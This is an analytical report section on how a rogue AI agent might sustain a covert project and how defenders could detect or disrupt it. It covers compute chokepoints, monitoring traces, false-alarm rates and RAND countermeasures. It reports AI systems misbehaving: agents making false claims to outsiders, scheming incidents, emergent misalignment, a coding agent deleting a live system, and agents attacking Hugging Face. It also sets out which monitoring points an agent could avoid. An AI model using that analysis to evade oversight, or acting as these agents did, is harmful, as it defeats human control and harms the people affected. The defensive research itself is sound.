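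Hardware failure is probably the smallest maintenance problem for a small project. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 59 per cent of them to the chips. That is roughly one fault a year for every ten chips. An agent using two chips could expect one about every five years, and on a rented server the host would normally deal with it. A project with a thousand chips would have about two faults a week, so technicians would regularly be handling its machines.

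Accounts need more frequent attention because payment cards expire, cloud companies ask customers to confirm their details again, and a police raid can shut down a bulletproof host. Renewing an account would expose a rogue agent to the same risk as opening one, that somebody asks who the customer is.

The software around an agent also changes, whatever the agent does. If the agent is running on a compromised machine, the owner's next update might remove it. An agent that used a closed model through its developer's service would lose the model when the developer withdrew it. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 16 months after releasing it in June 2024.

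Defenders neglect maintenance too, which can let a badly run project go undetected. In 2017, attackers took data from the American credit agency Equifax for 76 days. One of the company's monitoring devices could not inspect encrypted traffic because its security certificate had expired long before. Staff noticed the suspicious traffic almost as soon as they renewed the certificate.

### A simulated year in business

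Upkeep consists mostly of easy tasks that somebody has to do correctly hundreds of times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025) tested AI agents on this kind of work by giving each model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

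But every model had runs that went badly wrong, often after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and a model's working memory filling up, so simple forgetting does not explain them.

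A second version, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Gemini 3 Pro led at first, with an average final balance of $5,478. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018, around an eighth of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would earn. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the best ones probably earn more now.

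Andon Labs and Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in the spring of 2025, and the shop lost money. On 1 April, Claude told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. It then went back to normal, and Anthropic could not fully explain the episode or the recovery. Newer models made the shop mostly profitable later that year.

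A brief breakdown that a shop could survive might end a covert project, because in both of these cases the agent contacted outsiders and told them something false about itself or its business. The tests were also easier than a covert project, since the agents had nothing to hide and nobody was trying to find them.

### How errors add up

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, its chance of completing a task is

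*S* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

where *t* is the time a person would need for the task and *T* is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord found that this fitted METR's data on software tasks fairly well. By the same formula, an agent would need a *T* of about 13,000 hours to have a 90 per cent chance of completing 2,000 hours of work, roughly one person's working year.

This is probably too pessimistic for a long project. The formula assumes every failure is final, but the Zetas' network survived losing a tower. Ord noticed that people's success rates in the same data fell more slowly than the formula predicts, perhaps because people catch and correct their own mistakes.

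So the share of its mistakes that an agent repairs matters a great deal. Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes a month. If it repairs 99 per cent of them, it has a 9 per cent chance of getting through two years without leaving one unrepaired (0.99^240). If it repairs 99.9 per cent, the chance is 79 per cent. Nobody has measured this rate over months of unsupervised work, but the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made little use of correct criticism, which suggests the rate may be low.

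### Whether copies would drift apart

A project that used many copies of an agent would have to keep them working towards the same goal. Copies of one model start out identical, but each has its own experiences and keeps its own notes. A copy that takes over from another would learn the project's aims from those notes, which may be summaries of earlier summaries. Small errors could build up differently in each set of notes. If some copies also received further training, their weights would no longer match those of the other copies.

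*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Rauno Arike and colleagues, tested how well a single agent keeps to its goal. The researchers gave each agent a goal in a simulated trading job, then exposed it to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), but every model they tested drifted to some extent. A run of the year-long vending test takes tens of millions of tokens, so an agent that is steady over 100,000 could still drift over a much longer project.

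Further training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. A copy of an agent that learned a new skill through training might therefore stop sharing the project's aims, and the other copies might not notice.

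There is also evidence that copies of a model drift off topic when they talk to each other. Anthropic reported in Claude Opus 4's system card (2025) that when two copies of the model were left to talk freely, they turned to consciousness in at least 90 per cent of conversations, often ending in something like spiritual bliss. In the later phase of the office shop, the agent running it and a second agent acting as its boss sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

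The hundreds of copies that attacked Hugging Face kept to a common purpose, but the attack lasted only a few days and they all read the same message board. Copies that worked apart for a year would have much more opportunity to diverge. No public experiment seems to have tried this, so the speed and direction of any drift are guesses.

Human groups can split even while they depend on shared equipment, as the Zetas did when they broke with the Gulf cartel in 2010. According to Popular Science, the Zetas kept the radio network that the cartel's leaders had ordered, but the former Mexican official told VICE that they instead built a similar network of their own after leaving.

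### A model that stops improving

An agent that keeps the same weights would also fall behind newer models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years.

If the trend continued, the best model at the start of a two-year project would be about 28 points behind the best model at the end, a larger gap than the one between those two models. An agent built on open weights would start 3 to 12 months behind, or about 4 to 14 points at this rate, so it would be 32 to 42 points behind after two years.

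The agent would keep its abilities as it aged. A model that can rent a server and pay the bill today could presumably still do so in 2028 if the procedure stayed the same. Ageing would hurt it mainly at tasks where it had to outdo someone else, such as deceiving a fraud team or finding a flaw in software that newer models had already checked. The harm would also depend on whether its opponents used the newer models. A large cloud company probably would, but a small host that has left known flaws unrepaired for three years might not.

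If the agent replaced its model with a newer one, it would be handing its project to a system with different training and perhaps different aims. It would have no sure way to tell whether it could trust that system. Human developers have not solved this problem for the models they build.

Investigators could also run the newer tools on old logs. A monitoring system in 2028 might easily detect a pattern in logs from 2026 that no system could detect at the time.

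## Which of the five requirements can be monitored

A rogue agent could do much of its work unobserved, but it can't make its own chips or electricity and usually has to pay somebody for them. Some of the people it deals with might notice something odd, but nobody can watch them all. Investigators would do better to look for a monitorable chokepoint, which is something a project needs and can get from only a few suppliers, who can both notice misuse and stop it.

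### Four tests of a chokepoint

The definition sets four conditions. The project must be unable to continue without the resource, or monitoring it will only push the agent towards a substitute. The resource must have few suppliers, because investigators can't make agreements with thousands. *Click Trajectories* found that three banks handled nearly all the payments it studied, whereas MaxiDed could use hundreds of hosting companies. Misuse must look different from normal use, at least to the supplier. Finally, someone must have the legal right and the technical means to cut off the supply in time.

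Electricity passes three of these tests and is still useless for monitoring. An agent can't run without it, few companies deliver it to any one building, and those companies can disconnect a customer. But a rogue agent's electricity use looks like anybody else's, and two chips use very little power.

| Requirement | Is it essential? | Are suppliers few? | Does misuse look different? | Can somebody act? |
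|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: a closed model | No, an open-weight model can replace it | Yes, the developer and its licensed hosts | Sometimes, because the developer can often read the requests | Yes, the developer can close the account |
| Compute: rented servers | No, but the alternatives are harder | No, and new companies keep entering the market | Rarely, because the host sees activity and payments but not their purpose | Yes, once the host knows which customer it is |
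| Compute: owned hardware | No, an agent can rent | Few companies make the chips, but many sell them | Hardly ever after installation | Police can seize a machine once they find it |
| Money | Yes, unless somebody else unknowingly pays | Few card networks and stablecoin issuers, but Bitcoin needs no company | Sometimes, after a theft or fraud, but a modest server bill looks ordinary | Banks and stablecoin issuers can freeze funds |
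| Expertise | Yes | No, since anyone can download an open-weight model | Only if a hired specialist recognises the work | A specialist can go to the police, but nobody can recall published weights |
| Operational security | Yes | No, it consists mostly of the agent's own habits | No, since its purpose is to look normal | Only where the project relies on a shared service, as EncroChat's users did |
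| Maintenance | Yes, if the project is to last | Mostly the same suppliers as for compute and money | Rarely, because one renewal looks like another | Yes, a host can refuse to renew |

Nothing in the table passes every test. Compute comes closest. An agent needs compute, but it can replace any one source of it. The easiest source to monitor is a closed model on its developer's servers, and an agent could avoid using one altogether.

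Monitoring one source can still be worthwhile if the alternatives are worse for the agent. An agent that avoids closed models has to use open ones, which are 3 to 12 months behind, and one that avoids hosting companies needs a person to install its machines. Each restriction makes the project slower, weaker or more dependent on people who could expose it.

Maintenance repeatedly brings the agent back to the same suppliers, though it is not really a separate chokepoint. A host that noticed nothing when the agent opened its account may have better tools or stricter rules by the time the agent renews it.

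### Twelve traces of an agent

Bollinger and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt so far to list what people outside the AI companies could observe. From published research and their 14 interviews, they identified 12 traces and rated each for how feasible it is to collect and how valuable it would be for detection. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured how well any of the traces works. Each trace is also useful only if somebody is in a position to see it.

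| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Who would have to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which an AI system disobeys or manipulates its user | High | High | The user, who must also share the transcript |
| Doing far more than the task needs, or using great skill for a trivial aim | High | High | Somebody who knows the assigned task |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | A network operator or the AI company |
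| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High | Somebody with both the explanation and the logs |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying to other machines | Low, but high with regulatory access | High | A host, network operator or victim |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Anyone who reads the records |
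| Public code and leaked access keys | High | Medium | Anyone who reads the code |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | A person who noticed something and reported it |
| Weak security at companies that sell AI agents | Medium | Medium | Customers and security-rating firms |
| Shared habits, such as preferred hosts or quirks of language | Medium | Medium | An investigator with several sites to compare |
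| Odd sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium | The organisation running the agent |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low | A host or website |

The two traces with two high ratings would be of little use for detecting an agent that deals with nobody. The evidence is strongest for transcripts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 conversations that people had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming, in which an AI system pursues a hidden goal while avoiding oversight. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period.

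That is about one incident per 260 transcripts, but it doesn't show how often AI systems scheme, because people are more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one. The rise may also partly reflect more people using agents. An agent without users would not appear in the collection.

Several of the other traces are better suited to detecting an agent inside an organisation that trusts it, which Bollinger and colleagues consider the more urgent of their two scenarios. They cite a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, which came after a coding agent decided to delete and rebuild a live system instead of making a routine repair. The agent was using access that staff had given it, so tools that look for break-ins would not have flagged it. However, the records that would best reveal this kind of drift, such as those showing what managers wanted and what the system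 did instead, are mostly internal, so outsiders would have to infer it from changes in purchasing or budgets.

### Watching calls to AI companies

Bollinger and colleagues consider the most reliable place to look for a rogue agent to be network traffic to the companies that run leading models, which they call the "inference chokepoint." An agent that relies on such a model has to send a request for every step of its reasoning, and only a few companies have the hardware to answer. An observer who knows those companies' network addresses can therefore see which machines are contacting them.

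This claim has less support than its prominence suggests. Only four of the interviews informed the infrastructure chapter, and one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, supplied the phrase "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." In their own table, the researchers rate the method's feasibility as only medium.

Encryption makes these requests harder to monitor. An observer on the network can see that a machine contacted an AI company, but not the contents of the request, and the machines of a great many honest programmers contact these companies all day. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of traffic alone is not a reliable signal, and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out.

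It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Bollinger and colleagues write that none of their three priority methods depends on help from AI companies or national security agencies, but they also describe this one as close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications, which volunteers could hardly do on their own. AI companies are much better placed because they receive the requests. However, they do not always keep the content, since some business customers can turn off logging.

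The claim also depends heavily on what kind of agent investigators are looking for. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements:

- A company runs the agent in its own cloud environment. Outsiders normally see almost nothing, unless somebody leaves a log or a control panel exposed.
- A software vendor builds the agent into a product. The vendor can see patterns across its customers, but each customer sees only its own part.
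- The agent's program runs on a local machine and sends its reasoning to an outside model. This produces the traffic that the researchers want to watch.
- The agent and an open-weight model both run on the operator's own hardware. The researchers put the traces visible from outside at "close to zero".

They worry less about the last arrangement, running models on consumer hardware, because several interviewees thought such models were still weak. One software engineer described models on machines costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart" and expected rising hardware prices to push advanced AI further towards the big cloud providers.

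But much of the hardware a rogue agent might use, such as a pair of rented H100 chips, lies between a $5,000 computer and a leading laboratory's data centre. An agent running an open-weight model on rented chips would make no calls to an AI company, and would look like an ordinary customer to its host. As long as open-weight models stay behind the best closed ones, monitoring calls to AI companies will mostly catch agents that need the newest abilities. It could also catch an agent that ran on open weights but occasionally called a stronger closed model.

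### A partial test in July

Bollinger and colleagues say that nobody has validated their frameworks against real incidents, because nobody had confirmed any when they wrote the paper. They finished it on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

That attack is a rough test of the list. The agents were OpenAI's own and ran on its systems, so an outsider watching traffic to AI companies would probably have learned nothing. Hugging Face caught them by connecting several signs of an intruder on its own network. This fits the trace that Bollinger and colleagues call unexpected outside connections, which they rate as hard for outsiders to collect but much easier with regulatory access. The agents also started their messages with the same two letters, which helped investigators only after they had the transcripts.

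In this incident, therefore, people with access to internal records were better placed to detect the agents than those who relied on public information. This is only one case, however, and the agents made little effort to hide from people. An agent that tried harder to hide might leave fewer traces for either group.

### Why most alarms would be false

An AI security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of attempts to automatically flag abnormal behaviour on servers had "never really succeeded". Lists of warning signs compiled from earlier attacks worked better. Nobody has such a list for long-running rogue agents, because nobody has studied such an agent.

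Even a very accurate check would raise mostly false alarms if rogue agents were rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are rogue agents. Its check catches 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest customers. The check would raise nine true alarms (0.9 × 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

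In general, if a share *r* of customers are rogue agents, and the check catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the chance that an alarm is real is

*P* = *sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

When rogue agents are this rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more agents. A check that caught all ten would still raise 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. If a check caught nine but raised only 100 false alarms, about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real.

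A company could probably cope with a thousand false alarms once, since at an hour each they would take one analyst about half a working year. If the check ran every day and flagged different customers each time, the company would face about 365,000 false alarms a year. In practice, many of the same customers would trigger it again because their lawful business looks odd. An analyst could clear them once and ignore later alarms about them, but an agent cleared by mistake would then be safe from this check for a long time.

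The figure of ten is an assumption, and the real number may well be zero. Every alarm would then be false, and staff would learn to dismiss them. Even a true alarm may lead to nothing, as OpenAI's did in June.

American banks and other financial firms already have to report suspicious activity, and they filed about 4.6 million reports with the US Treasury in the 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, reported in 2018 that law enforcement typically followed up about 4 per cent of its members' reports. The institute wants lighter rules, and a report that nobody follows up at once may still help a later case. But the figures suggest that a similar duty on cloud companies might produce a large number of reports, most of which might go unused.

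### Combining signals

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose it has the same accuracy and the company investigates only customers who fail both. Together, the checks would catch 81 per cent of the ten agents and wrongly flag only one honest customer in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The company would then have about eight true alarms and one false one.

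Real signals are seldom independent. A small, honest start-up in another country might run its chips all night, pay in stablecoins and have no website, all because it is new and short of money. If 20 per cent of the honest customers who failed the first check also failed the second, the company running the checks would have about 200 false alarms and eight true ones. That would still be much better than 1,000 false alarms, but only about 4 per cent of the alarms would be real.

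The best combinations therefore use different kinds of evidence. A host's record of chip use and a bank's record of where the money came from are less likely to both be wrong than two measures of chip use.

Requiring several signals also makes the company more likely to miss an agent. With three such checks, it would catch about 73 per cent of the agents, and fewer if agents that passed one check tended to pass the others. The company could instead investigate anyone who failed either of two independent checks, which would catch 99 per cent of the agents but raise about 2,000 false alarms. The choice would depend on how much harm one missed agent could do and how many investigators the company could afford.

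### The cost in privacy

Almost everyone whose records such a system examined would be innocent. In the example, the company checks 999,990 honest customers to find ten agents. How much this matters depends on which records the system examines. A host already knows how busy each customer's chips are and when the bill was due. Reading people's requests to an AI model is far more intrusive than using those records, because the requests may contain medical questions, legal problems and trade secrets.

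Combining signals adds to the problem. Different organizations tend to hold the independent evidence, so the bank, the cloud company and the network operator would have to share what they know about the same person. A government could use the combined records to look for dissidents or journalists, and criminals would have good reason to steal them.

Companies could limit the intrusion by first checking records they already hold, then looking more closely only at the roughly 1,000 customers who fail that check, perhaps after a court has approved the request. The other 999,000 would lose little privacy. But the first check would have to be good enough on its own, since an agent that passes it never reaches the second.

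Bollinger and colleagues propose a milder measure, a shared database where people who run agents on their own machines could choose to share security logs. They admit that a malicious operator would not take part. One of their interviewees thought voluntary sharing of AI safety data was "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

Some honest customers would also lose their accounts. If a host faces a large fine for keeping a rogue agent and no penalty for turning away a student in Lagos, it will probably turn the student away. Banks have turned away whole groups of customers in this way under money-laundering rules. Any duty to report suspicious customers would therefore need a way for people to appeal.

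### Whether buying compute is easy to stop

People who take rogue agents seriously disagree about how hard it would be to cut off their compute. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that AI safety researchers paid too little attention to agents that copy themselves and adapt in the wild, and wanted a nonproliferation treaty to come first. Commenters on LessWrong debated the post in detail.

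One commenter thought that such agents might well get money through crime, which is difficult to prevent, but would then find it hard to buy compute, because those payments are "relatively easy to stop". The commenter added that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect.

Another commenter replied that large numbers of untracked chips already exist worldwide, and that many sellers and landlords ask few questions. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might choose looser ones to attract business. A third commenter thought it could be very difficult to stop people from buying or renting single eight-chip servers, and somebody reported renting three of them the week before without an identity check.

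The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The commenter who doubted that controls would work argued only that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely. That commenter accepted that the world could keep such agents away from most chips and limit their scale, and that the agents' position would worsen as people handled new chips more carefully. Neither side predicted that a few such agents could take over the world.

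The disagreement was mainly about small projects, and the sceptics seem to be right about those. Sellers can easily stop a sale once they know who the buyer is, but the controls discussed so far do little to help sellers identify buyers, and know-your-customer rules mostly concern much larger customers. Renting two chips costs about as much as an employee, and the order looks like thousands of others.

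The optimists have a better case for an agent built on a leading model. One commenter's rough calculation assumed a model large enough to need 20 eight-chip servers. At the prices Air and colleagues give, those 160 chips would cost $3.5 million to $5.6 million a year. A customer spending that much usually talks to a salesperson and signs a contract, and far fewer companies could supply that many chips.

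An agent that stole money to buy compute might be easier to find than one that earned it honestly, because the victim of a theft is likely to report it, while a seller of compute has little reason to report an ordinary purchase.

### Delay, defend, detect and disrupt

No single chokepoint is reliable, so defenders would need several kinds of measure. These can be organised into four layers, which delay the spread of dangerous abilities, defend possible targets, detect hostile activity and disrupt it. The layers were designed to counter AI agents that carry out cyberattacks for months without supervision, but most would also affect an agent that was only trying to stay unnoticed.

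**Delay** means keeping the most capable models away from those who might misuse or lose control of them. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, so a data centre can slow any attempt to copy them out by limiting how much data leaves each day. At ten gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte file would take 200 days to copy, and by then newer models would have overtaken it. Developers can also give vetted defenders the first access to dangerous abilities. Neither measure restricts an open-weight model after its release, so delay gives the other layers more time but does not replace them.

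**Defend** means repairing the weaknesses that an agent could use to take over other people's machines. AI already helps with this. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 68 per cent, at an average cost of $152 per task. Installing repairs takes longer. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to use, while attackers began exploiting them in about five days. Hospitals and small utilities are often slower still, because they can't easily switch off their systems for an update.

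**Detect** covers the methods already described, along with decoys. A decoy, or honeypot, is a machine or account that looks useful but has no real purpose. Decoys raise few false alarms because honest customers have hardly any reason to touch them. *Perry* (Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that AI attackers spent about 90 per cent of their commands on decoys. Decoys are much less useful against an agent that pays its bills and doesn't break into anything.

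Detection also requires organisations to share evidence, because a bank, a hosting company and an AI company might each have one small piece that means little without the others. Security companies already exchange information about human hackers, but cloud companies and AI developers would have to participate more and would need an agreed way to report suspicious behaviour by AI agents.

**Disrupt** means cutting off an agent after someone finds it. A host can start with simple steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a password or slowing the customer's chips, and switch off the power only if the evidence is strong. The company that runs the model can usually act fastest. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Within about ten days it had banned the accounts, warned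 affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It could do this because the attackers were using a closed model on Anthropic's own service.

Each layer is weakest against a small agent that uses an open-weight model, rents its own server and harms nobody. Delay doesn't help once the model is published, defending other people's machines doesn't affect an agent that rents its own, and disruption can't start until someone detects the agent. Stopping such an agent depends mostly on whether its host notices something.

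### What remains if detection fails

Late detection makes the response more expensive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes a process that runs from detection and verification through response to recovery. During the response, people first contain the system by denying it the infrastructure it needs, then remove the threat before lifting the restrictions. If they lift the restrictions first, any surviving copies can start again.

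The framework has three classes of severity. In the mildest, responders watch more closely and isolate particular machines. In the middle one, they shut down parts of networks, deny compute and coordinate across countries. In the worst, they shut down power and industrial production, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. A small covert project would rank well below the catastrophes the framework was built for, but it could move up the scale if it grew undetected.

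*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do at the far end of that scale. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens the survival of the government or of humanity. It considers only measures that could have worldwide effect and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice, and it finds three that meet these criteria.

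The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would have a strong effect over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary building materials would weaken the pulse, and large data centres might be especially well shielded. The pulse could also wreck the power grid that people depend on, and other nuclear states might mistake it for the start of a war and launch their own nuclear weapons.

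The second is shutting down the internet, which has no central switch. The large companies that carry traffic between networks could stop doing so, but many are outside the United States. The system that turns website names into network addresses depends on 12 organisations, nine of them American, but if they shut it down, stored copies would keep most names working for about a day. People could also disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet, but there are more than 600 active or planned cables and more than 1,000 exchange points, too many to disable them all. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but that this would be immensely difficult and would leave other routes open. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its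 removal without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread and use up computing power the rogue AI needed, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these relatively more likely to work, partly because defenders could give a hunter whole data centres to run on. But these tools don't exist yet. One that humans could reliably control might be too limited to defeat the rogue AI, and a less limited one might become a second rogue AI.

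Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore especially important. The first conclusion partly reflects the paper's scope, which excludes local measures and anything that requires long cooperation between countries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* supports the case for preparation but isn't an independent check, because its author reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on related work by Vermeer.

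*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants doubted that they could respond effectively once the agents had spread, and stressed the need to prepare in advance. The exercise shows how people reason under pressure, not how a real agent would behave, but its participants reached conclusions similar to Vermeer's by a different method.

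Vermeer's paper makes an exception for cases where authorities know which targets matter and don't need a worldwide effect. Vermeer thinks other measures would probably be better in those cases, such as cutting power to one group of data centres. This exception is important for a small covert project, though even cutting power would be excessive against an agent on a single rented server, because the host could close the account.

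Early detection matters because these local measures become less reliable as an agent spreads. If investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have an 81 per cent chance of finding both copies when there are two, but only a 12 per cent chance of finding them all when there are 20 (0.9^20). Those odds would improve if the copies behaved alike, but investigators would still need to find the first copy while its host could shut it down without disrupting anyone else.
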